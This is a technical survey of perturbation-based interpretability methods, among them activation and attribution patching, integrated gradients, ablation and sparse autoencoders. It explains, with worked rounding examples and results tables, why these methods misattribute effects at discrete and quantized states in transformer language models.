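# Interpretability methods based on continuous perturbation, applied to discrete and quantized internal states

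## The methods and the discrete states they are applied to

Interpretability research in machine learning tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Many of its methods work by perturbation. A researcher changes a number inside the network, or calculates what a very small change would do, and attributes the resulting change in output to that part of the network. Several of these methods come from calculus and treat the network as a smooth function of continuous quantities. But a modern language model also has discrete states, which are quantities that can take only a countable set of values. Its input text is represented as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, some of its layers use only a few components from a list and skip the rest, and many of its stored numbers are restricted to a small set of widely spaced values. Whether a perturbation method gives a correct answer for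 a discrete state depends on what the method assumes about the quantity it changes.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), each numbered in a vocabulary of V entries, and the model looks up a learned vector, the embedding, for each token. Each position in the text then has a running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer of the model adds to it. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that the model's components read from and write to.

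Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between positions, and a feedforward network, or MLP, which then transforms the vector at each position separately. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with key vectors at this and earlier positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one using the softmax function, and uses those weights to sum the value vectors at the same positions. An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer and one position.

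After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into V scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. A sampling step draws one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) write the model as a map M from token sequences {1, …, V}ᵀ, where T is the length of the prompt, to logits in ℝⱽ. The map has discrete inputs and real-valued outputs, and it does not include the sampling step.

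### Activation patching and its linear approximation

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a model's computation, made to see what else changes. In activation patching, the change consists of copying in an activation from a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first and saves its activations, then runs it on the second but overwrites the output of one MLP with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises against the logit for "Rome", that MLP carries information about the landmark. Let a be the activation that the model computes on its own, a′ the one from the other prompt, and M(·) a single score taken from the output, such as the difference between the two logits. The effect of the patch is

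M(a′) − M(a).

The effect of copying an activation between runs depends on the direction of the copy. The clean prompt produces the behavior, and the corrupted prompt does not. Suppose the behavior depends on a component C that responds only when both A and B do. Copying A's clean activation into the corrupted run doesn't restore the behavior, because B is still corrupted, but copying A's corrupted activation into the clean run breaks it. If either A or B is enough to make C respond, the first copy restores the behavior and the second leaves it intact.

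Each patch costs one further run of the model. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, so nobody patches them all. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effects from a gradient instead:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · (a′ − a).

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute every term of this formula for all components. Nanda estimates that this reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 for the heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

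The formula is the first term of a Taylor series. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as ½ δᵀHδ plus a smaller remainder, where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M at a. Their bound on the remainder requires M to be twice continuously differentiable around the whole line segment from a to a′. The estimate itself requires only a derivative at a, but that derivative has to be informative about M as far away as a′. This holds only partly even in ordinary continuous models. Nanda found the approximation decent for small components, such as the output of one head, but bad for the whole residual stream. In a small model that completes Python documentation strings, Syed and colleagues found that the estimated effects were weakly related to the true ones (R² = 0.27). The same estimates nevertheless recovered known circuits, the subnetworks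 responsible for a task, better on average than an established search method that runs real patches. Researchers therefore mostly use attribution patching to shortlist candidates, which they then check with activation patching.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient at a single point can miss an effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. Its gradient at x = 2 is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

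Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline input b to the real input x. The attribution to the i-th coordinate is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. Multiplying its average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

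The method's attributions add up to F(x) − F(b), the difference in output between the input and the baseline. This property is called completeness. The proof applies the fundamental theorem of calculus along the path, and a footnote adds the condition that F must be continuous everywhere and have integrable partial derivatives.

Completeness fixes only the total of the attributions. The method divides that total among the coordinates using the gradients at points between b and x, which assumes that the model's behavior at those points is relevant to its behavior at x. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, and the points in between are dimmed versions of the original. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero embedding vector. The vector halfway between zero and the embedding of "Paris" is generally not the embedding of any token.

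### Ablation, and what a real activation avoids

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how the model's behavior changes. The three common variants differ in what replaces the activation a. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation with its value from a run on another input. Resample ablation is therefore the same operation as activation patching from a corrupted prompt into a clean one.

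Zero ablation assumes that zero stands for absence. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they consider the mean "slightly more principled" for that reason. However, the mean of several possible values may not be a possible value itself. Kramár and colleagues exclude both kinds of ablation from their definition of a component's effect, on the grounds that the model never produces the inserted values. A valid state of a given point in the model is a value that the model can produce there.

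An activation copied from a real run is a valid state because the model produced it, and patching it in requires none of the assumptions above. M(a′) − M(a) is the difference between two evaluations of the model, so it involves no derivative, no point between a and a′, and no special role for zero. If the model contains a discrete choice further on, the patched run recomputes that choice from the new values. Patching still has the weaker requirement that a′ make sense alongside the activations left unchanged, which researchers usually meet by using two prompts that differ in a single detail.

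Activation patching can corrupt a prompt by swapping words, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", or by adding random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the original words, which produces vectors that match no token. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Noise produced a peak of importance in the middle layers two to five times as high as word swapping did. They suspect, on tentative evidence, that noise puts the model into conditions that did not occur in training, and they recommend swapping words.

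### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far need a choice of unit to change, and a single coordinate of an activation often has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, called features. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an activation x passes through an encoder and a decoder:

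z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

Each entry of z measures how strongly a feature is present, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant, TopK, which drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) applies a ReLU autoencoder to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

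A researcher can then patch or ablate one feature at a time by changing its entry in z, but the decomposition is only approximate. When Gao and colleagues replaced the original activations with the output of their largest autoencoder, GPT-4's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

### Where discrete states occur

The table lists the places where discreteness arises, with the part of the state that remains continuous.

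| Place | Discrete part | Continuous part | Exact or near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | The token's number in the vocabulary | None before the embedding lookup | Exact |
| Attention concentrated on one position | Which position gets nearly all the weight | The weights themselves | Near |
| Expert routing | The set of experts that run | Their mixing weights and outputs | Exact |
| Top-k features in an SAE | The set of features left on | The strength of each | Exact |
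| Codebooks | The index of the nearest entry | None after the lookup | Exact |
| Rounded weights | The grid value of each weight | The activations that pass through | Exact, but fixed |
| Rounded activations | The grid value of each number | None, apart from any unrounded scale | Exact |
| Sampled text | The token drawn | The probabilities before the draw | Exact |

Mixture-of-experts models use expert routing. They replace a feedforward layer with many parallel ones and run only a few per token. In the standard form, given in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), a linear router computes a score for each expert, s = W_r x + b_r. The k experts with the highest scores run, and a softmax over those k scores sets their weights in the output. A codebook is a fixed list of learned vectors, and a model with a codebook replaces an activation with the nearest vector on the list. This is a common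 way to turn images or sound into tokens. Sampled text includes the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that combines several of these discrete states. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 552 billion parameters in its main network, of which 16 billion are active for each token it writes. Its decoder layers read a window of recent tokens and 512 selected entries from the stored context. Some layers reuse an earlier layer's selection, so one discrete choice determines what several layers read. Two other modules compute a hash of the last two, three or four tokens (a fixed scrambling of their numbers) and use it to look up vectors in tables of about 16 million rows. The model also stores its main keys and values in four-bit precision. Images, by contrast, enter as continuous vectors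 from a vision network, so an image "token" in this model is not a vocabulary entry.

DeepSeek's previous generation of models already had much of this. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes early layers that choose experts using a hash of the token's ID instead of a learned score. In the smaller model of that generation, 21 of the 41 long-range attention layers select their top 512 entries, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026).

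### Exactly and nearly discrete states

A step in the computation is exactly discrete if a smooth change in its input either leaves its output fixed or makes it jump. Softmax attention weights, by contrast, vary smoothly with the scores and, in exact arithmetic, are always strictly between 0 and 1. With two positions whose scores differ by 10, the larger weight is 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.99995. The head behaves almost as if it had selected one position, but the derivative of that weight with respect to its score is still about 0.00005.

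A top-k step combines a discrete selection with continuous values. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) separates the two in its formula for the TopK autoencoder, where feature j has the value aⱼ if it belongs to the selected set S and 0 otherwise. The values vary continuously as long as S stays the same. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses different scores for the two parts. Its router adds a correction to each expert's score when selecting the set, to spread the work evenly, and then weights the selected experts by their uncorrected scores.

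How much rounding matters depends largely on the spacing between the allowed values. Even a 16-bit format rounds numbers, but its values, up to 65,536 of them, are close enough together that researchers usually treat them as continuous. The four-bit format in DeepSeek's cache has only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a sign and multiplied by a scale that 16 neighboring numbers share.

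The effect of rounding also depends on whether the designers rounded the weights or the activations. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that OpenAI's open models store their expert weights at 4.25 bits per parameter. Those weights are constant while the model runs, so rounding them adds no jumps to the way the output depends on an activation, but rounding the activations does. *Every Expert Counts* (2026), which describes a method for running models with four-bit expert weights, notes, however, that rounding the weights changes the hidden states and that later routing decisions can therefore differ from those of the 16-bit model. A researcher who studies the 16-bit version may be looking at experts that the four-bit version does not run on the same text.

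## Why derivatives and interpolation fail at a jump

Rounding is the simplest discrete step, and a single rounding is enough to make several of these methods fail. Let

y = 10 · round(x),

where round(x) is the whole number nearest to x. Moving x from 0.4 to 0.7 takes round(x) from 0 to 1 and raises y by 10. Moving x from 0.4 to 0.45 leaves y at 0. The table compares these true effects with three estimates. The last of them, the straight-through estimator, is a substitute gradient that treats a rounding or snapping step as if it were the identity.

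| Change in x | True change in y | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Straight-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.4 to 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Activation patching evaluates y at both values of x, so it gives the true effect in both rows. Discrete states cause five separate problems. Two concern derivatives, and the other three can also mislead researchers who use ablation or activation patching.

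### The gradient is zero almost everywhere

If a function f is constant on each of a series of intervals, its derivative f′(x) is zero inside each interval and undefined at the jumps between them. For y, the jumps are at 0.5, 1.5 and so on. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a change δ as f′(x) · δ, which is zero no matter how large δ is or how many jumps it crosses.

A gradient can also be zero in a smooth model. Syed and colleagues point out that attribution patching fails if the score is the KL divergence between the patched model's output and the original output. KL divergence measures the difference between two distributions, and it is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero. It curves upward from that point, so its second derivative still contains information about the effect of a patch, whereas on a flat piece of the rounding function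 every derivative is zero.

### A jump on the path breaks completeness

Integrated gradients can correct for a gradient that is uninformative at one point if the function is continuous. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained five copies of a small transformer to check nested brackets, then replaced each component's activation with its average and measured the change in loss. The correlation between attribution patching's estimates and the measured changes ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 and was negative for three of the five. With integrated gradients and 32 points on the path, the correlation was above 0.9995 for all five. As McCann notes, completeness guarantees this agreement, so the result mainly confirms that 32 points were enough.

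The method works there because the change in output is spread over some length of the path. A jump has no length. Suppose that F is smooth along the path from b to x except at m points, where it jumps by J₁, …, Jₘ. The attributions then add up to

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(b) − (J₁ + … + Jₘ).

The only jump in the example is 10, at x = 0.5, so the total is 10 − 10 = 0. Using more points does not change this, and neither does giving some parts of the path more weight than others, as in the variants that *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) analyzes, because the gradient is zero at each point used.

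Sundararajan and colleagues did not claim completeness for functions with jumps, because their proof requires continuity. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that even continuity is not enough. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. They proved completeness when F is differentiable at almost every point of the path and is Lipschitz, meaning that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Rounding is not Lipschitz, because the ratio of output change to input change grows without limit as two inputs approach the boundary from opposite sides. The inputs 0.4999 and 0.5001, for example, are 0.0002 apart, but their outputs differ by 10.

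A very steep continuous function, such as attention that switches abruptly from one position to another, satisfies the condition but can still make the calculation inaccurate in practice. Suppose the smooth curve 10/(1 + e^(−10,000(x − 0.5))) replaces the step in y. The exact integral of its gradient from 0.4 to 0.7 is 10. If a researcher divides the path into 300 equal pieces and estimates the integral from the gradient at the middle of each, the result is about 1.3. Using the gradient at the end of each piece, so that one point falls exactly on 0.5, gives 25. Comparing the estimate with F(x) − F(b) reveals both errors, and also reveals a missed jump.

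*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) presents a known method for adding the jump back, developed to explain credit decisions made with decision trees, whose scores are constant between jumps. The method replaces the step with a series of increasingly steep continuous functions, applies integrated gradients to each, and takes the limit. For y, this gives the correct value, 10.

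With several variables, the limit depends on which series of functions they choose. If the boundary is perpendicular to one variable's axis, as in a decision tree, they assign the whole jump to that variable and prove that no other choice satisfies their axioms. The proof does not extend to slanted boundaries, which are normal in neural networks because a discrete choice usually depends on a weighted sum. For example, suppose y = 10 · round(x₁ + x₂), with x₁ rising from 0.2 to 0.26 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.44. Smoothing the step along the sum assigns 2 to x₁ and 8 to x₂, in proportion to their changes. Patching the variables one at a time assigns 0 to x₁ and 10 to x₂.

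### What the straight-through estimator measures

Researchers who train networks with rounded weights face the same zero gradient, which would leave the weights unchanged. They usually get around it with the straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The forward pass still rounds, but the backward pass sets the derivative of the rounding step to 1. In the example, dy/dx becomes 10, so the estimates are 10 × 0.3 = 3 and 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Bengio and his coauthors call the estimator "clearly" biased. They note that it has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but that this isn't guaranteed when the gradient passes through more layers.

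The straight-through estimator's answer of 3 is the exact change in the average of y when uniform random noise between −½ and ½ is added to x before rounding. Yang and Aamodt (2025), in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, show that rounding with this noise averages to the identity function. At x = 0.4, the noisy value has a 40% chance of exceeding 0.5, so the average of y is 4. At x = 0.7, the chance is 70% and the average is 7. The actual system has no noise, so y changes by either 0 or 10.

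Even that interpretation requires the computation after the rounding step to be linear. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) derives the general case for a random choice among K options, represented by the vectors e₁, …, e_K. The true gradient depends on the differences f(eᵢ) − f(eⱼ) between the outputs for two options. On average, the straight-through estimator replaces each difference with ∇f(eⱼ) · (eᵢ − eⱼ). Attribution patching uses the same approximation and has the same error when f is curved. For example, if y were 10 · round(x)², moving x from 0.4 to 0.7 would still raise y by 10, but the straight-through estimate would be 0 because the slope of 10r² is zero at r = round(0.4) = 0.

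The estimator's success in training is weak evidence that it works for attribution. Training can tolerate a gradient that is sometimes wrong because later updates can correct the mistake, but an attribution has no later step to correct it. Yang and Aamodt consider the estimator "sufficiently good" in general, but they also describe weights that oscillate across rounding boundaries at low precision. They combined it with finite differences, which measure how the loss changes when the weights move a small distance each way. For a small image classifier with two-bit weights, this raised accuracy on a 100-class test from 62.7% to 70.1%. With a better rounding scheme that learns its own step size, accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 72.9%, well within the variation between runs.

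Finite differences can detect a jump because they evaluate the actual function, but the slope they give depends on the step size. At x = 0.4, the slope [y(x + h) − y(x − h)]/(2h) is 0 for h = 0.05 and about 16.7 for h = 0.3.

### The inserted value is not a valid state

An intervention that inserts an invalid state measures the model's response to something that never occurs. In the example, only whole numbers are valid after the rounding step. If round(x) is 0 for half of a dataset and 1 for the other half, mean ablation inserts 0.5 and y becomes 5, which the system can never produce without the intervention.

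The response outside V also depends on details that have no effect on the model's behavior. Suppose that r₁ and r₂ can each be only 0 or 1, and compare two formulas for the output:

F = 10r₁r₂ and G = 10r₁²r₂.

F and G agree on all four possible inputs. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 5 to each variable under F, but 6.7 to r₁ and 3.3 to r₂ under G. Both pairs add up to 10, so both pass a completeness check. Sundararajan and colleagues count it as a strength of their method that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs always receive the same attributions. For discrete states, that guarantee holds only if the networks also agree on the impossible inputs between the valid ones, and training on valid states doesn't ensure that they do.

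Sundararajan and colleagues raise a related concern about tests that alter an image's pixels. The score may drop simply because the network never saw anything like the altered image in training. Swapping one valid state for another avoids this problem. Changing r₁ from 0 to 1 while r₂ = 1 raises the output by 10 under both formulas.

### A change smaller than the margin disappears

The margin is how far a score must move before a discrete choice changes. For rounding, if |δ| is less than the margin at x, then round(x + δ) = round(x), so the change has exactly zero effect. At x = 0.4 the margin is 0.1, so moving to 0.45 has no effect.

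Activation patching correctly gives 0 here, but a researcher may wrongly conclude that the component responsible for the change is irrelevant. Suppose x is 0.40 and two components would each add 0.06 to it. Patching either one alone gives round(0.46) = 0 and no effect. Patching both gives round(0.52) = 1, and y rises by 10. A ranking based on single patches would put both components at the bottom. The same problem occurs with top-k selection, where a small change in a score matters only if it changes which k entries are highest.

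Averaging over many inputs recovers part of what is lost. If the values of x in a dataset are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, adding 0.05 to all of them pushes 5% across a boundary. For those inputs y rises by 10, and for the rest it does not change, so the average effect is 0.5. The straight-through estimate is also 0.5, so it can match the average effect over a dataset even when it is wrong for every input.

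The same loss occurs in training. Yang and Aamodt report that their method loses precision when it stores weights in 16 bits, because the format is too coarse for small updates. They say DeepSeek-V3 still used 32-bit weights in training for the same reason.

### Later computation restores what was removed

Let b(a) be a later component that depends on the activation a, and write the output as M(a, b(a)). Replacing a with a′ has the total effect

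M(a′, b(a′)) − M(a, b(a)).

The total effect, M(a′, b(a′)) − M(a, b(a)), can be zero even when the direct effect, M(a′, b(a)) − M(a, b(a)), is large. This happens in the rounding example if the rounding step has a backup s, so that y = 10(r + s) with r = round(x). The backup is 1 when x is above 0.5 but r is 0, and is 0 otherwise. At x = 0.7, r is 1 and supplies the whole output of 10. Setting r to 0 changes s to 1, so y stays at 10. If the researcher also holds s at 0, y falls to 0.

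The total effect correctly describes what happens when r is removed, but mistaking it for the direct effect, which describes what r was contributing, makes r look unimportant. Continuous networks have this problem too. Attention weights sum to one, so reducing one increases the others, and the output may barely change if the other positions hold similar information. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, a method that removes this "self-repair" from the gradient. On one set of prompts for Pythia-410M, it reduced the typical error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. For the five most important heads, however, it was less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 tests. Zhang and Wang note that GIM was designed for a different purpose, finding faithful connections between components.

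Discrete steps can fully restore a removed value that a backup only partly replaces. If the missing value is 1 and a backup in a continuous network supplies 60% of it, the rest of the removal's effect remains visible. A later rounding step would turn the 0.6 back into exactly 1 and hide that effect. A model may also restore a deleted reasoning step by writing it again.

### The error in a smooth network

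Attribution patching is inaccurate even without jumps. In their 2023 comparison, Syed and colleagues found an R² of 0.27 and a line of best fit with a slope of 0.53, which means the estimates were typically about twice the true effects. For the largest outliers, they moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and found that the effect rose quickly and then leveled off, so a straight line drawn from the starting slope overshoots it.

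Of the two parts of the error in Zhang and Wang's formula, ½ δᵀHδ and a remainder, the first is usually the larger. The remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where the constant L₃ limits how quickly the second derivatives in H can change between a and a′. Their reliability score compares the first part with the attribution-patching estimate,

R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M(a) · δ|).

A score near zero means the estimate is probably accurate, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. This requires only the Hessian-vector product Hδ, which one more backward pass can compute without constructing H. For large patches, dividing the path into K steps and correcting each one reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

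Zhang and Wang also examined where the curvature comes from. An earlier approach used the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, but the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Most of the error therefore comes from how later layers respond to the patch.

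The next table gives their main results. Each number is the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the years task, it completes a date that must be later than another, and in the facts task it completes factual statements.

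| Task and model | Attribution patching | Corrected, 1 step | Corrected, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Names, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Names, Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Years, GPT-2 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
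| Years, Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Years, Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Years, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Facts, Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

The correction works well on the names task, except for Pythia-410M, where the patches are so large that a single step overshoots. On the facts task, most of the error remains. It also remains with integrated gradients, which should approach the true effect as the number of points grows. On the names task with Pythia-410M, the error of integrated gradients was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35, so using too few points does not explain the remaining error.

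The correction partly fixes the estimate for a GPT-2 attention head that helps detect repeated names. The head's true effect is 0.77, the seventh largest. Attribution patching gives 0.17 and ranks it 27th, while the one-step correction gives 0.40 and ranks it 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 correctly flags the original estimate as unreliable, but the score also produces many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

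### The same correction at a jump

All of this assumes that M is twice continuously differentiable between a and a′. At x = 0.4 in the rounding example, the gradient and the second derivative are zero, so the corrected estimate is 0 + 0 = 0. Dividing the path into more steps only adds more zeros. The reliability score is 0/0. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite when the estimate is zero, so their procedure would flag the component and then fail to correct it.

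The straight-through estimator makes the diagnosis worse because it treats y as the straight line 10x. This line has no curvature, so R̃ is exactly 0, which incorrectly indicates that the estimates of 3 and 0.5 are perfectly reliable when the true effects are 10 and 0.

Zhang and Wang note that the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, with its ReLU or top-k step, adds another source of error, and they leave measuring it to future work. They did test the correction on autoencoder features in two layers of GPT-2. The encoder used a JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero below a threshold and leaves it unchanged above, so its output jumps at the threshold. Attribution patching was already almost perfectly correlated with the true effects (0.9996 or higher), and the correction reduced its remaining error by 82% in one layer and 86% in the other. But the test changed feature values after the encoder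 had computed them. Changing a feature's value at that point moves the residual stream in a fixed direction, and the rest of GPT-2 responds smoothly, so no feature crosses the threshold in this test. A patch made before the encoder could push features across it and switch them on or off.

Exact measurements avoid this problem. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small sample of components, find the median error of the gradient estimates, and add it to every estimate they did not check. They use the remaining computation to patch the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computation only on the largest estimates.

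An exact patch includes the effect of any jump it crosses, but the researcher has to patch the right component. A component that acts only through a rounding step has an estimated effect of zero, so it is never among the largest estimates and only the sample can find it. The method makes 256 exact measurements per layer, and a layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons. The median is also insensitive to a few large errors. This makes it robust in a smooth network, but it means that finding one jump does not correct the estimates for other components.

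## Word tokens at the input

The lookup that turns a token's number into an embedding has no derivative, because token numbers are integers. Researchers get around this by treating the embedding as the input. The layers after the lookup accept any vector of the right length, and in an ordinary transformer the output varies smoothly with that vector. Gradients with respect to an embedding are therefore generally not zero. The output also has no jumps along a straight line between two embeddings, so the attributions of integrated gradients still add up to the difference in output between them.

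Only V points in the embedding space correspond to tokens, where V is the vocabulary size, and a straight line between two of them generally touches no others. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) examines how six open models behave between tokens. If the models simply interpolated, the probability of an output would move from its value for one word to its value for the other. In about 20% of cases, a measure of departure from this pattern exceeded 0.05, which is too much for simple interpolation to explain.

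### Integrated gradients on text

For a prompt of T tokens, the input X is a matrix with one row per token, and the baseline B has the same shape. The method averages the gradients of a score F at the N mixtures B + (k/N)(X − B), for k = 1 to N, and multiplies the average by X − B, entry by entry. The sum of each row is that token's attribution.

All rows move together, so halfway along the path every word in the prompt is half baseline. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses this procedure with 50 mixtures to find the words that lead Phi-3 models to classify a prompt as a test. The score is the logit of "Evaluation" minus the logit of "Deployment", so a positive attribution means the token pushes the model toward "Evaluation".

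In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined the individual gradients along such a path in Llama-3.2, starting from a baseline of zeros. Near the baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few positions. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of attention heads to put weight on the earliest tokens regardless of content. In the middle of the path, words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. At the real input, the gradient highlighted "Columbia", the word that led the model to predict "liberal". The large gradients near the baseline dominated the average, so integrated gradients obscured that word.

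They also tested the rankings by replacing the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measuring the change in the log-probability of the correct next token. A larger drop means a better ranking. The table compares integrated gradients (IG) with a simpler method that multiplies the gradient at the real input by the embedding and needs about a twentieth of the computation. The model predicts the last word of a passage in one task and translates from German in the other.

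| Model and task | IG, replaced by zeros | Gradient × input, replaced by zeros | IG, replaced by padding | Gradient × input, replaced by padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, last word | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, last word | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.80 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 1B, last word | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −1.34 | −1.17 | −0.42 | −0.43 |

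Integrated gradients is clearly worse for Llama and equally good for Qwen. For the two Gemma models, the zero-vector test shows sizable differences, but they disappear when a padding token replaces the removed tokens, so the test probably caused them. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues also rank tokens by the length of each row of attributions, which discards the sign, instead of by its sum. By contrast, *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer models, reports that integrated gradients gave the most reliable attributions of the gradient methods it compares, in both language models and vision-language models.

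### The choice of baseline

The attributions explain the difference F(X) − F(B), so they depend on what the baseline B represents. The usual baselines are zeros, the padding token (which fills unused positions), the mask token (which stands for a hidden word in models like BERT) and the mean of all embeddings. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score, F(B), is near zero.

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, found that the mask token meets this condition better than padding. With 100 tokens, the model's output was 0.07 for an all-mask input and 1.12 for an all-padding input. With a single token, the outputs were almost the same, at 1.36 and 1.40. They suggest that the mask token is more neutral because BERT learned to fill it with any word.

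Researchers usually compare attributions using two removal tests. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score after removing the highest-ranked words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those words, so lower is better. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) ran both tests with four baselines (mask, padding, zeros and the mean) on a RoBERTa model that detects goal-directed language. The mask baseline consistently did slightly worse than the other three, although it had the smallest completeness error. They chose zeros, which did about as well as padding and the mean in the removal tests and usually gave an output closer to zero.

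These results conflict, and the studies used different models and tasks. The mask token has a clearer meaning in a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in masked positions throughout a text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it as the baseline for such a model, on the grounds that training made it represent "no information at this position". Models that generate one token at a time have no equivalent, and zeros and padding are both unfamiliar inputs to them. Even in the diffusion model, masking replaces a whole token, so training covers the two ends of the path but not the mixtures between them.

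### Paths that stay near real words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a path that bends toward real words. They measure the distance from real words with the word-approximation error. For a path with points w₁, …, wₘ, it is

WAE = (1/m) Σₖ minᵥ dist(wₖ, eᵥ),

where eᵥ is the embedding of token v. The error is zero if every point is a real token.

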